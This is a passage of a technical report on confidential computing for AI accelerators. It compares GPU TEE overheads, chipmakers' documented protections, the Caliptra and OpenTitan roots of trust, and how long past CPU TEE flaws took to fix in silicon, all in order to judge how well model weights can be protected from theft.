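| Yin and Wang | Qwen3.6 27B, one B300 | Standard | 21% |
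| Yin and Wang | Qwen3.6 27B, one B300 | One setting changed | 9% |

Yin and Wang report a loss of about 1 percent for the last row because they compare it with an unprotected server that uses the same changed setting. That setting stops the server from preparing one step while it finishes the previous one, which slows an unprotected server too. The table instead compares both of their rows with the unprotected server at its fastest, as a buyer would. Most of their figures come from single runs, so small differences may be noise.

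The groups disagree about why standard software is slow in confidential mode. The Confidential.ai team found that each command from the CPU to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in that mode. The serving program vLLM sent about 185 commands per step, which would add 2.3 milliseconds, close to the measured increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Yin and Wang also studied vLLM but ruled out the commands as the cause. They traced nearly all of the delay to 1,138 small data transfers to the GPU, each of which took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32.

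Both explanations could be right, since the groups tested different models, GPUs and versions of vLLM. Either way, developers can recover much of the loss by changing software, without waiting for a new chip. For example, they can combine many commands into a single batch that the GPU replays. They can also load models faster by sending the weights through several secure channels at once, which let Yin and Wang cut the loading time of a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

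Software cannot eliminate the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. In the Confidential.ai tests, all-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of about 16 percent, though the paper reports it as 10 percent. Small messages between GPUs took four times as long. The effect on a whole service depends on how much time the GPUs spend communicating. Encryption reduced throughput by about 14 percent when MiniMax-M2.7 generated answers of 256 tokens. The loss was much smaller for answers of 2,048 tokens, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt.

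A developer can also reduce this loss by splitting the model across GPUs differently. As prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss grew from 9 to 14.5 percent with tensor parallelism but fell from 11 to 2 percent without it. The paper attributes the difference to the splitting method, but it tested one model on four GPUs and another on eight, which may also have contributed.

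Training throughput on eight GPUs fell by 10 to 13 percent, entirely because of encrypted communication, so a developer would need about 11 to 15 percent more GPU time to finish the same run. Neither group measured communication between servers, so the slowdown for a frontier training run is unknown.

### What other makers document

In early 2026, elsiejang1 surveyed public documents on American developers' hardware and found no accelerators other than Nvidia's GPUs with documented confidential computing on the chip. Large customers may know more under confidentiality agreements, and a chip may contain security circuits that its maker has not yet announced.

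Google's seventh-generation TPU has a root of trust, a secure boot process and controls on debugging. But a Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and that Google might plan to add it if demand grew. Private AI Compute, which Google announced a month later, may therefore protect the server around the TPU without a TEE on the chip itself.

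Amazon's Nitro System isolates customers from each other and from Amazon's staff. It can also confirm that a server is running approved software before a key service releases the decryption key for the model weights. Its enclaves have run only on CPUs, and elsiejang1's survey does not show that Amazon's Trainium chip can both block the host from its memory and sign a report of its own state. elsiejang1 also found no documented memory encryption on Trainium or Inferentia, but this matters less, since the H100 supports confidential computing without encrypting its HBM.

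According to the survey, AMD's Instinct GPUs can connect to a confidential virtual machine through SEV-TIO but have no TEE of their own. This description leaves some doubt, because a GPU that supports TDISP must have some security circuits to lock its settings and identify itself. VentureBeat contrasts Nvidia's rack with AMD's competing Helios rack, which it says prioritises open standards for connecting chips. Open standards could make it easier to combine products from several companies, but using them does not mean the links are encrypted.

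Developers' own chips are the hardest to judge. OpenAI, for example, has published nothing about confidential computing on its Jalapeño chip. A developer that runs its own chips in its own data centers has no cloud operator to exclude, so it may decide that guards and access controls are enough. But its own administrators could still be a threat.

### Removing the CPU

Every Nvidia design so far requires the customer to trust a CPU. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) proposes an accelerator that needs no trusted CPU. The researchers, from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich, built a prototype by changing the software and firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU). The host still schedules the work but handles only ciphertext.

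1. The NPU checks its firmware as it boots. The model's owner and the user then each agree on a secret key with the NPU, whose identity rests on a key in its fuses.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and the small programs that carry out the model's arithmetic. The owner also computes a tag, which only someone with the key could produce, over the correct sequence of programs.
3. The host copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted data into the NPU's memory and puts the tasks in a queue.
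4. When the host asks the NPU to run the model, the NPU first removes the host's access to that memory and to the task queue.
5. The NPU checks that the tasks point to the approved programs in the approved order.
6. It decrypts the weights and data, runs the model, and encrypts the answer with the user's key. Only then does it let the host read the answer.

The fifth step, task attestation, stops an attack that encryption alone would not stop. A hostile host could add a task that copies some of the weights into the answer, then request the answer as usual. The NPU normally allows every operation involved.

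The prototype generally slowed Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters by less than 0.1 percent, because the NPU decrypts the weights only once. A model with 125 million parameters slowed more, by 16 percent with a 50-token input and 0.9 percent with about 2,000 tokens. The prototype processed one request at a time in these tests.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from an industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call this approach promising. They note that Blackwell, by contrast, relies on a CPU's TEE to isolate its memory and verify its code. They also suggest restricting an accelerator to a few large programs that engineers have checked for leaks, which would not need the chipmaker's help.

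Ascend-CC was built for one NPU with 32 gigabytes of memory, so it does not show how to protect a model spread over many chips. Dhar and colleagues exclude side channels, and their security analysis is informal. They argue that the approach would also suit GPUs and TPUs but did not test it on either. If they are right, a maker could add the protection to some existing chips through firmware, as Nvidia did with the A100, and avoid a new design cycle. The chip would need to have a root of trust already, as well as a way to cut off the host's access to memory. Only the maker could sign the new firmware.

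### The weakest chip

The table gives the strongest protection each chip's published documents support. The dates for Nvidia and OpenAI are when the hardware first appeared.

| Chip | Date | Protection on the accelerator | Links between accelerators | Trusted CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, one GPU | 2022 | Firewall around HBM; attestation | Not used | Required |
| Nvidia H100 or H200, eight GPUs | 2022 onwards | Same | Plaintext | Required |
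| Nvidia B200 or B300 | 2024 onwards | Same; HBM encryption disputed | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs | Required |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | TEE across the rack | Encrypted, up to 72 GPUs, by Nvidia's account | Required; Nvidia's own |
| Google TPU, seventh generation | Survey of early 2026 | Root of trust and secure boot; no TEE documented | None documented | No accelerator TEE to extend |
| Amazon Trainium | Survey of early 2026 | No TEE documented; platform isolation around the chip | None documented | No accelerator TEE to extend |
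| AMD Instinct | Survey of early 2026 | Connects to a CPU's TEE | None documented | Required |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 2026 | None published | None published | Unknown |
| Huawei Ascend 910A with Ascend-CC | 2024 prototype | Host locked out of memory; task attestation | Not covered | Not required |

elsiejang1 claims that complete copies of the same weights are only as safe as the weakest chip holding them. This is slightly too optimistic, because every additional place the weights are held gives a thief another chance. Suppose a developer keeps a model on three kinds of chip, and the chance of theft in a year is 1 percent for two of them and 10 percent for the third. If the risks are independent, the total is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90), or 11.8 percent. Eliminating the risk from the two safer chips would reduce the total only to 10 percent, while reducing the third chip's risk to 1 percent would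 bring the total down to 3 percent.

If a model is split equally across eight GPUs, a thief who breaks into one gets about an eighth of the weights. But the GPUs are usually identical, so the same method will probably work on the other seven.

Which chip is weakest also depends on the attacker and on where the chip is housed. An attacker who controls the host's software would find a confidential H100 much harder to compromise than an ordinary accelerator. But a physical attacker could find an unprotected TPU in one of Google's guarded buildings harder to attack than eight H100s in a rented hall, where the links between the GPUs carry plaintext.

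If a developer needs every kind of chip it has for its most valuable weights, it must wait for the last supplier to deliver protection. Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell, for example, covers only part of Anthropic's fleet, which also includes TPUs and Trainium. If Google and Amazon needed new silicon to add a TEE, and both agreed in January 2027 to include one in a future chip, first use would come in April 2029 at Jalapeño's pace, not counting the time to replace older machines.

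## Open root-of-trust designs and how fast they were adopted

An accelerator can't have a TEE without a root of trust, the part of the chip that checks the firmware and signs attestation reports. Most chipmakers design their own and keep the details secret. In 2019 Google launched OpenTitan, an open design for a separate security chip. In October 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open design that any chipmaker can build into its products for free. The two projects test whether sharing a design makes a root of trust available sooner.

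### Why most designs are closed

Chipmakers developed roots of trust for their own products. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written after the announcement, Microsoft and Google each wanted a different form of root of trust in their suppliers' chips. AMD received both sets of requests and pushed for a common standard.

At the time, large cloud and server companies put a separate security chip on the motherboard. *Caliptra*, the CHIPS Alliance's specification for the design, warns that a reasonably skilled attacker can get around such a chip by placing an interposer on its wiring. A root of trust inside the processor is much harder to reach.

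The variety also makes operations harder for cloud companies. One server may contain a CPU and an accelerator with different roots of trust and a network card with none, but the customer needs to know whether to trust the machine as a whole. A 2023 talk on Caliptra at the chip conference Hot Chips called these differences a "massive drain" on operations.

The owner of a model's weights can check the signature on a closed chip's attestation report but not the design that produced it. That design might have flawed boot code, include a debugging command that exposes the keys, or leave some firmware unmeasured. Even after auditing Nvidia's software, Gu and colleagues could not tell which of two controllers handles attestation on the H100.

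Outsiders can look for such problems in an open design. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to assess Caliptra in August and September 2023, before its first full release, and NCC Group published the results in its *Public Report* (2023). But a buyer still can't confirm that the factory built the published design into the chip, and the circuits around it may remain closed.

### Inside Caliptra

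Caliptra is a small computer inside a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* describes a 32-bit processor core, VeeR EL2, which uses the open RISC-V instruction set and starts from 96 kilobytes of fixed boot code. Separate circuits handle encryption and signatures, and a key vault holds secret keys that firmware can use but cannot read.

The complete current version has about 1.64 million logic gates, roughly 62 percent of them for cryptography. An engineer told SemiAnalysis that the original version took up well under one square millimetre on a 7-nanometre process, so the silicon itself costs a chipmaker little.

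Caliptra derives the device's identity in layers:

1. The manufacturer stores an encrypted random seed in the fuses. At each full restart, the hardware decrypts it into a device secret, uses the secret to derive a permanent identity key, and erases the secret. The manufacturer certifies the identity key at the factory.
2. The chip's owner can burn in extra random data, which Caliptra uses to derive a second identity key. Someone who stole the device secret before delivery could not work out this key.
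3. The boot code takes the secret behind the second key, C₀, and computes C₁ = HMAC(C₀, H(F₁), s). HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, F₁ is the first piece of firmware, and s records security settings such as whether debugging is on. The boot code derives a signing key from C₁ and certifies it with the second identity key.
4. The first firmware mixes C₁ with a hash of the main firmware to get C₂, and derives the main firmware's signing key from that. It passes on C₂ but keeps C₁ to itself.

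A change to any layer therefore changes every key above it. If an attacker steals C₂ through a flaw in the main firmware, the manufacturer can issue a corrected version, which will have a new key that the attacker cannot derive. Both the manufacturer and the chip's owner have to sign Caliptra's firmware, so neither can replace it alone.

Caliptra also stores measurements of the rest of the chip's firmware. Before running the next piece of firmware, each piece measures it and saves the result in Caliptra. Caliptra can hold eight measurements before its own main firmware starts. If the chip tries to add more, it has to turn attestation off until the next full restart, because the record would be incomplete.

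When a verifier asks for a report, Caliptra's hardware signs the stored measurements. Its firmware can request a signature but cannot choose the key or change the values. The weak point is earlier, because the first releases relied on the chipmaker's boot code to supply accurate measurements. The specification lists false measurements from the chip as a threat but gives no mitigation.

### What it leaves out

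Caliptra can check a chip's firmware and sign reports, but it does not encrypt memory or protect the compute cores. The Hot Chips talk compared it to a door that records who enters a room, whatever is inside. On a chip like the H100, Nvidia would still need the copy engines that encrypt data and the firewall around the HBM. Without these protections, an accelerator with Caliptra could produce accurate reports while the host read the weights from its memory.

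Version 2.1 of the project manages encryption keys for self-encrypting storage drives, which may hold model weights before use, but not for an accelerator's HBM, so this gap remains.

Engineers from the chip companies Marvell and Altera have proposed that Caliptra also supply keys to the circuits that encrypt memory, PCIe links and network traffic. CHIPS Alliance (2026), the industry group that manages Caliptra, announced that version 1.0 of the proposal was due at a conference in October 2026. A chipmaker that adopted it would still have to design the memory encryption engine.

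Chipmakers themselves also have to handle physical countermeasures, certification and integration with the factory's process. The threat model excludes attacks that open the package. It covers an attacker who measures the chip's power use or disturbs its voltage, but the specification only recommends countermeasures against these attacks.

### Four releases in two years

Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, announced Caliptra jointly with the other three companies at the Open Compute Project's 2022 summit. Version 0.5 consisted of specifications, with the hardware code to follow. The project moved to the CHIPS Alliance that December, according to RISC-V International's *CHIPS Alliance Welcomes the Caliptra Open Source Root of Trust Project* (2022).

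The dates in this table come from the roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* slides, except for version 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced a month after its planned date. The last column assumes that a chipmaker begins logic design on the release date, so first use comes 22 months later at the pace of OpenAI's Jalapeño, or up to 37 months later at the older pace.

| Release | Date | Main additions | Estimated first use |
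|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement, signed reports, owner's approval of firmware | December 2025 to March 2027 |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Bug fixes, faster signature checks | July 2026 to October 2027 |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | Quantum-resistant signatures; secure boot and recovery for the whole chip | February 2027 to May 2028 |
| 2.1 | October 2025 | Quantum-resistant key exchange; keys for encrypted drives | August 2027 to November 2028 |

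Version 2.0 made the largest change to Caliptra's role by letting it check and approve the rest of the chip's firmware before that firmware runs. A verifier can therefore rely less on the chipmaker's boot code.

### Announced chips and shipped chips

SemiAnalysis reported that Microsoft and Google were aiming to put Caliptra in their own silicon in 2024, with AMD soon after. However, Shah (April 2024) wrote in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* that the first chips would reach the market in 2026. The two dates may refer to different stages, since a chip designed in 2024 would ship later. The 2026 date fits the estimates above.

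Microsoft has since made Caliptra sound more widespread than the evidence supports. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, claims "broad adoption" but does not name a chip. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025), a set of Microsoft conference slides, shows Caliptra as part of Azure's security design, but the chip it describes as deployed is the Azure Integrated HSM, which stores customers' keys. Microsoft says that every new Azure server has this HSM, but does not say that the HSM contains Caliptra.

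After the same conference, held in August 2025, TechRadar listed Caliptra 2.0 in Azure's security stack. The roadmap gave April 2025 as the date for version 2.0. Fabrication alone takes about six months, so Microsoft could hardly have installed chips based on the finished 2.0 design by August.

The clearest example of a specific product is Axiado's Trusted Control/Compute Unit, which offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option. This chip manages and secures a server and is not an AI accelerator. Axiado has demonstrated it working with servers based on two generations of AMD's Epyc processors, but that does not establish that customers have received it. Shah says Marvell has also worked on developing Caliptra, but that is even weaker evidence of adoption.

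None of these announcements identifies an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra. One may still have shipped by late 2026, since chipmakers do not always disclose which blocks they use. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, taped out in the second half of 2025, more than a year after the roadmap's date for version 1.0, so Nvidia may have had time to include it. A buyer who needs Caliptra should ask for confirmation that a chip includes it.

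### OpenTitan took longer to ship

OpenTitan took six or seven years from its public launch to reach customers. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) dates the launch to 2019 and the start of production fabrication to 2025. In March 2026 Google announced that Chromebooks with the first OpenTitan chip, made by Nuvoton, were on sale. Google also expected to start using the chip in its data centers later that year.

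The OpenTitan and Caliptra schedules are not directly comparable because OpenTitan is a complete chip, while Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into their own processors or accelerators. Nuvoton could ship OpenTitan as soon as the security chip was ready, but a chipmaker with a finished Caliptra block still has to wait for the rest of its chip.

OpenTitan's developers also had to build much of the process for designing open security hardware. They run more than 40,000 tests every night, covering over 90 percent of the design's code and functions. Google does not say how much of the wait came from this work. Google has begun a second generation, which will give a better idea of how long OpenTitan takes when the tests and tools already exist.

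### Whether large buyers drove adoption

SemiAnalysis concluded from conversations with engineers that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in all the computing, networking and storage-controller chips they bought. That requirement would be a strong incentive to adopt Caliptra, since few data-center chipmakers can afford to lose both customers. Andrés Lagar-Cavilla, an engineer at Google, directly supported part of this view in 2024 when he told Shah that Google was working with suppliers to ensure that their chips, including GPUs, contained Caliptra.

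Large buyers shaped the project. The specification sets out what every device in a cloud platform should have, and its narrow scope makes the block easier for many suppliers to accept. But the buyers did not fully control it. The four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so if each has one vote, Google and Microsoft cannot outvote AMD and Nvidia.

There is less evidence that buyers have enforced a requirement. Intel was not among Caliptra's developers in 2024 and was promoting its own security technology, yet Google launched its confidential H100 service on Intel CPUs in 2025. A rule for future chips could have exempted those CPUs, which Intel had designed earlier. By August 2026 Intel belonged to the CHIPS Alliance and had a speaker on a panel about Caliptra and related technology, but neither fact shows that its chips contain Caliptra.

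Buyers therefore probably explain why competing chipmakers agreed on one design. Their influence on shipped products is unproven.

### Whether reuse shortens later lead times

The CHIPS Alliance credits Caliptra's shared development with reducing time to market. This is plausible because a chipmaker can start from working hardware code, firmware and published tests. Verification takes about half the time in a typical chip project, so reusing tests could save more time than reusing circuits. Google is already adapting OpenTitan blocks for Caliptra, and lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, is helping to extend the tests for Caliptra 2.2.

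Caliptra saves time on only one block, though, and the whole chip has to be ready before tape-out. If a chipmaker finishes its root of trust six months early but is still designing the memory system, the chip ships no sooner. Caliptra would also barely change the time spent on architecture, fabrication and qualification. A company making its first accelerator would benefit most, whereas Nvidia already has a root of trust it can reuse.

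A shared block could also help when chip designers are asked to add a TEE late in a project, as Nvidia's existing parts did on the H100. A chip that includes Caliptra would already have an identity key and a way to sign reports, so the main remaining task would be memory protection. No chipmaker has yet published a comparison of projects with and without Caliptra, so the amount of time saved, if any, is unknown.

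Chipmakers will also ship old versions of the block, because the four releases came six or seven months apart and a chip takes years to develop. A chip designed around version 1.0 can receive new firmware, but it cannot gain the circuits for quantum-resistant signatures added in version 2.0. Because chipmakers are meant to use the project's code unmodified, a mistake in the fixed boot code could end up in chips from several companies.

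## Flaws that only new chips could fix

Chipmakers can repair a flaw in a TEE in three ways. They can issue a firmware or microcode update that customers can install with little more than a restart. They can issue an update that permanently slows the chip or disables a feature. If the flaw is in circuits or boot code that no update can change, they have to make a new chip.

The best evidence of how long these repairs take comes from CPUs, because researchers have been attacking CPU TEEs for about a decade. Flaws in CPU TEEs also matter to GPU customers, since a model's weights pass through a confidential virtual machine on the CPU before they reach an H100.

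### Foreshadow

Foreshadow let an attacker read data inside Intel's SGX enclaves. To save time, a processor starts work on later instructions before it has finished checking earlier ones. If a program tries to read an address that isn't available to it, the processor blocks the read. But before the block took effect, affected Intel chips could briefly use a copy of the data from their fastest cache, where enclave data is unencrypted. The processor discarded the result, but left traces that the attacker could detect by timing later memory accesses.

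*Foreshadow-NG* (Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) dates the discovery to January 2018. Intel then found two related variants, which threatened operating systems and hypervisors. The flaws became public on 14 August 2018. By then Intel had released microcode updates, and matching updates for operating systems and hypervisors came out the same day, according to eWeek's *Intel SGX at Risk From Foreshadow Speculative Execution Attack*.

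How much the repair slowed a company's servers depended on how the company used them. ServeTheHome heard from its contacts that servers without virtual machines barely slowed down. On servers that ran several customers' virtual machines, a major part of the repair was turning off Hyper-Threading, which lets each core work on two tasks at once. ServeTheHome regularly saw Hyper-Threading improve performance by 30 percent in its tests. A company that lost all of that gain would do 23 percent less work per server (1 − 1/1.3) and need 30 percent more servers to do the same work.

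Foreshadow also exposed the keys that SGX used for attestation. For privacy reasons, an SGX report did not identify the machine that signed it. Decipher's *What IT Needs to Know About Foreshadow* quotes the researchers' warning that one compromised machine could therefore undermine trust in every other SGX machine.

According to bit-tech, Intel said the hardware fix would first appear in Cascade Lake, its next generation of mainstream server chips, and in new PC processors due later in 2018. Cascade Lake launched in April 2019, eight months after the disclosure. Intel could move that fast because it had already announced the relevant hardware changes in March 2018, after the discovery of Spectre, a related group of flaws.

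However, Cascade Lake did little for companies that wanted to use SGX, because Intel's mainstream server chips did not get SGX until Ice Lake launched in April 2021. These companies waited 32 months from the disclosure for a mainstream server with both SGX and the built-in fix, partly because of Intel's manufacturing delays.

### Three generations of AMD's SEV

AMD introduced SEV in 2016 and an improved version, SEV-ES, a year later, according to The Record's *Two attacks disclosed against AMD's SEV virtual machine protection system*. SEV encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that SEV did not protect the registers, the small stores inside a CPU core that hold the values it is working on. Whenever a virtual machine paused for the hypervisor to do something for it, the CPU saved the registers to memory in plaintext,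 where the hypervisor could read or change them.

SEV-ES encrypts the saved registers but does not protect the integrity of memory. The hypervisor still controls which physical memory page holds the data at each of the virtual machine's addresses. Without decrypting anything, it can swap one page for another, restore an old copy of a page, or make two addresses point to the same page. In May 2018 researchers used this control in an attack called SEVered, which made a virtual machine send out its own data.

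AMD closed this gap with SEV-SNP, which adds an ownership table for the whole server. The table has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page, so a server with one terabyte of memory needs a table of about four gigabytes. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address where it should appear, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. Here is how the table exposes a swapped page:

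1. A virtual machine stores a secret at address A. The hypervisor has placed A in physical page X, and the virtual machine has accepted X.
2. A hostile hypervisor points A at page Y instead. To get past the ownership check, it also changes Y's entry to list the virtual machine as the owner and A as the address.
3. The hardware clears the "accepted" mark whenever the hypervisor changes an entry, and only the virtual machine can set it again.
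4. When the virtual machine next reads A, the CPU finds the mark missing and raises an error. The virtual machine has already accepted a page for A, so it knows that someone has interfered, and it should shut down.

AMD could not add this to older chips because the CPU has to check the table as it translates each address. The first chips with SEV-SNP were AMD's third-generation Epyc server processors, known as Milan, which launched in March 2021, 34 months after SEVered.

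Owners of older chips never got a fix. AMD (2021) acknowledged two more papers on attacks against SEV, one of which could let an attacker run code inside the virtual machine. The Record reports that both attacks also worked on SEV-ES.

### Leaks through repeated ciphertext

SEV-SNP still let the hypervisor read a virtual machine's encrypted memory. AMD's chips encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks and vary the encryption with each block's physical address. The ciphertext is C = E(K, a, P), where K is the virtual machine's key, a the address and P the plaintext. Two blocks that hold the same value therefore have different ciphertexts, but writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

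An attacker who watches one block can tell whether its value has changed, and may learn which ciphertext represents a familiar value such as zero. Suppose a program swaps two numbers in memory only when the next bit of a secret key is 1. The hypervisor can see whether the two blocks changed, and so learn the key one bit at a time. This is called a ciphertext side channel.

The leak could expose weights in two ways. A confidential virtual machine often holds the key that decrypts them, so an attacker who gets that key does not need to read the weights from memory. Unmitigated Risk also lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels. On an H100, the GPU's firewall stops the host from reading the protected part of the HBM, encrypted or not, so HyperTheft does not mean the hypervisor could do the same to a model running there.

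*CIPHERLEAKS*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, showed in August 2021 that a hypervisor could recover cryptographic keys by watching the encrypted registers. AMD released a firmware update for Milan that scrambles register values differently each time the CPU saves them. AMD had no equivalent update for earlier chips and advised their owners to follow good security practice.

The same leak in ordinary memory became public in May 2022. The chip encrypts memory with a fixed circuit in the memory controller, and AMD offered no update that changed how it worked. AMD (2022) instead advised programmers to disguise their most sensitive data. For example, a program can store a fresh random number beside each secret so that the whole block changes on every write. This uses more memory, and programmers have to find and rewrite all the code that handles secrets. AMD said the techniques might not suit every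 situation.

AMD's hardware response was ciphertext hiding, in which the memory controller blocks anyone else from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) says the company introduced it with Zen 5, the processor design in the server chips that AMD launched in October 2024. The launch came 29 months after the memory leak became public and 38 months after the register leak did.

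Ciphertext hiding is optional, so a customer has to make sure the cloud company has turned it on. The attestation report shows whether it is active, and a virtual machine can be set not to start without it. Ciphertext hiding does not stop someone who taps the memory bus.

On older chips, attackers kept finding new uses for the leak. *Heracles* (2025) describes how a hypervisor can make the chip re-encrypt a page by moving it to a new address, which gives the attacker many more ciphertexts to compare. AMD does not count such side channels among the attacks SEV-SNP is meant to stop. A chipmaker that takes this position may still fix a leak, as AMD did, but customers have no promised fix to plan around.

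### CacheWarp and other flaws that updates fixed

CacheWarp also broke SEV-SNP's memory protection, but AMD fixed it with microcode. A hostile hypervisor could use an instruction that empties the CPU's cache without saving the contents to memory. This could discard a virtual machine's latest changes and leave it running on old data, such as an outdated record of whether a user had logged in.

AMD disclosed CacheWarp on 14 November 2023 along with a microcode patch for Milan. Server owners could load the patch without replacing the motherboard's firmware, and AMD expected no loss of speed. AMD's bulletin listed the minimum versions that should appear in an attestation report, so a key server could refuse unpatched machines. Zen 4, the next generation, had been on sale for a year and did not appear to have the flaw.

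AMD has also used updates to fix several later flaws in SEV-SNP. Two involved the ownership table, which the chip did not protect properly while setting it up. The table itself needed new silicon, but AMD could correct the way the chip prepared it. SecurityWeek reports that the RMPocalypse attack worked on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips, and that AMD sent patches to server makers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack on Zen 5 that stopped the chip from setting up the table at all. AMD listed firmware updates for that flaw too.

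Even a flaw in the update system doesn't always require a new chip. AMD's processors checked microcode signatures with a weak method, so an administrator could load a forged patch. According to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*, AMD fixed the flaw with another microcode update.

### A secret that no update can replace

In May 2026 Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that an attacker could extract the secret behind Milan's attestation keys using only software. AMD had designed these keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not expose newer versions. Let S be the secret in the chip's fuses and H a hash function. Leaving out some later steps, firmware with security version n gets a value made by hashing S repeatedly:

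kₙ = H²⁵⁵⁻ⁿ(S)

Version 20 gets S hashed 235 times, and version 21 gets S hashed 234 times. Anyone with version 21's value can hash it once more to get version 20's, but nobody can compute version 21's value from version 20's. So after AMD fixes a flaw and raises the version number, an attacker who broke the old firmware cannot sign reports as the new version.

The scheme fails if someone obtains S, because S yields the value for every version, including versions AMD has not yet released. Shen and Qin obtained S by combining a flaw in Milan's fixed boot code with missing protection in the circuits that control the fuses, which let them forge a report for any firmware version.

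AMD can't replace the boot code or the secret in chips it has already sold. Shen and Qin propose repairs that include changes to the boot code, the fuse circuits and the way the chip derives its keys, all of which would require new chips. In the meantime, a cautious developer could stop its key server from releasing keys to any Milan machine. The owner of an H100 in one of these machines might then have to replace the CPU, and probably the motherboard, but could keep the GPU.

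### How long the repairs took

Each wait in the table runs from public disclosure of the flaw to the launch of the first chip with the fix. Some waits therefore look shorter than they were, because chipmakers often learn of flaws before the public does.

| Weakness | Disclosed | Interim measure | Fix in silicon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext registers under SEV | 2017 | None | SEV-ES, 2017 | Under a year |
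| Swapped or outdated memory under SEV and SEV-ES | May 2018 | None | SEV-SNP on Milan, March 2021 | 34 months |
| Foreshadow, Intel servers in general | August 2018 | Microcode and software updates; Hyper-Threading off on some servers | Cascade Lake, April 2019 | 8 months |
| Foreshadow, mainstream servers with SGX | August 2018 | Same | Ice Lake, April 2021 | 32 months |
| Ciphertext side channel, registers | August 2021 | Firmware update on Milan | Not needed on Milan | None |
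| Ciphertext side channel, memory | May 2022 | Customers rewrite sensitive software | Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5, October 2024 | 29 months |
| CacheWarp | November 2023 | Microcode update on Milan | Zen 4, already on sale | None |
| Milan's attestation secret | May 2026 | Withhold keys from Milan machines | Changes proposed | Open |

The three longest waits lasted 29 to 34 months, slightly more than the 27 months estimated earlier for adding a security feature at the pace of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. Three cases are too few to establish a typical wait, and each wait depended on when the chipmaker was next due to launch a product. A fix can arrive much faster when the chipmaker is already working on it, as happened with Cascade Lake.

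### What is known about GPUs

There is much less public evidence about flaws in GPU confidential computing. The weaknesses that Gu and colleagues found in the H100 did not expose a model's weights, and some might be easy to repair. For example, Nvidia could probably protect the partly readable request queue with new software and firmware. But it might need a new chip to protect SEC2's completion signal, if SEC2's hardware prevents it from encrypting data.

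The H100's plaintext NVLink traffic is the clearest case of a GPU weakness that needed new chips. Nvidia documented it as a limitation, so researchers did not have to discover it. Protected PCIe was the interim measure. Blackwell, which can encrypt NVLink, reached its first cloud preview 25 months after the first H100 systems were due, and the driver that could use this encryption across eight GPUs came later.

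An attacker can also get around a sound GPU by deceiving the customer about where it is. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues obtained an Intel attestation key by tapping a server's memory bus. They used it to forge the CPU's report, then added a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer. Two applications accepted the reports even though their work was running without any TEE. Shen and Qin's attack suggests that someone with only software access to a Milan server could try the same deception with a forged AMD report.

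### What the intervals mean for a first accelerator TEE

Suppose a chipmaker's first accelerator with a TEE enters use in April 2029, and researchers publish a flaw in its circuits a year later. If the repair takes 29 to 34 months, as it did in the slow CPU cases, the corrected chip will launch between September 2032 and February 2033. A developer that keeps buying the flawed chip until then and uses each one for five years will be running the last of them until late 2037 or early 2038. It could move its most valuable weights off those chips at once only if it had enough other protected machines.

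An accelerator company might do better than that because it works on several generations at once. If the flaw was found just before a new chip's tape-out and needed only a small change, the corrected chip could be in use about 13 months later at Jalapeño's pace. But a major change, like AMD's ownership table, would have to go into a chip still at the architecture stage.

Accelerator designers can also avoid some of the mistakes that CPU makers have already found. AMD took eight years to get from SEV to ciphertext hiding, whereas the H100 blocked the host's view of protected GPU memory from the start. But a designer who adds encryption to an accelerator's HBM will face the same trade-off between security and capacity that Intel did, and will have to settle it before tape-out. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel adopted repeatable encryption on its server chips partly to raise the memory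 SGX could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel told them that no microcode update could change the encryption circuit.

Designers can make more of the chip repairable by putting more functions in firmware. That does not help if an attacker gets the secret stored in the fuses, so the small amount of boot code and circuitry that guards it needs the most checking before manufacture.

### Whether published flaws are a bad sign

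A long list of published flaws can also mean that people are looking for them and the chipmaker is fixing what they find. For example, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a nine-month review of TDX by Google, with Intel's help. The reviewers considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed 10 security problems. The most serious could have let untrusted code run with the privileges of the software that sets up TDX, which would have exposed every protected virtual machine. Intel dealt with the problems before it released the chips.

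However, the team mostly reviewed source code and documents. It had no test machines and no access to the microcode or the hardware design, so it was least able to check the parts that would be hardest to repair later. AMD and Google also audited AMD's security processor before the first release of SEV-SNP, but the flaws that exposed Milan's attestation secret became public 62 months after the chip's launch.

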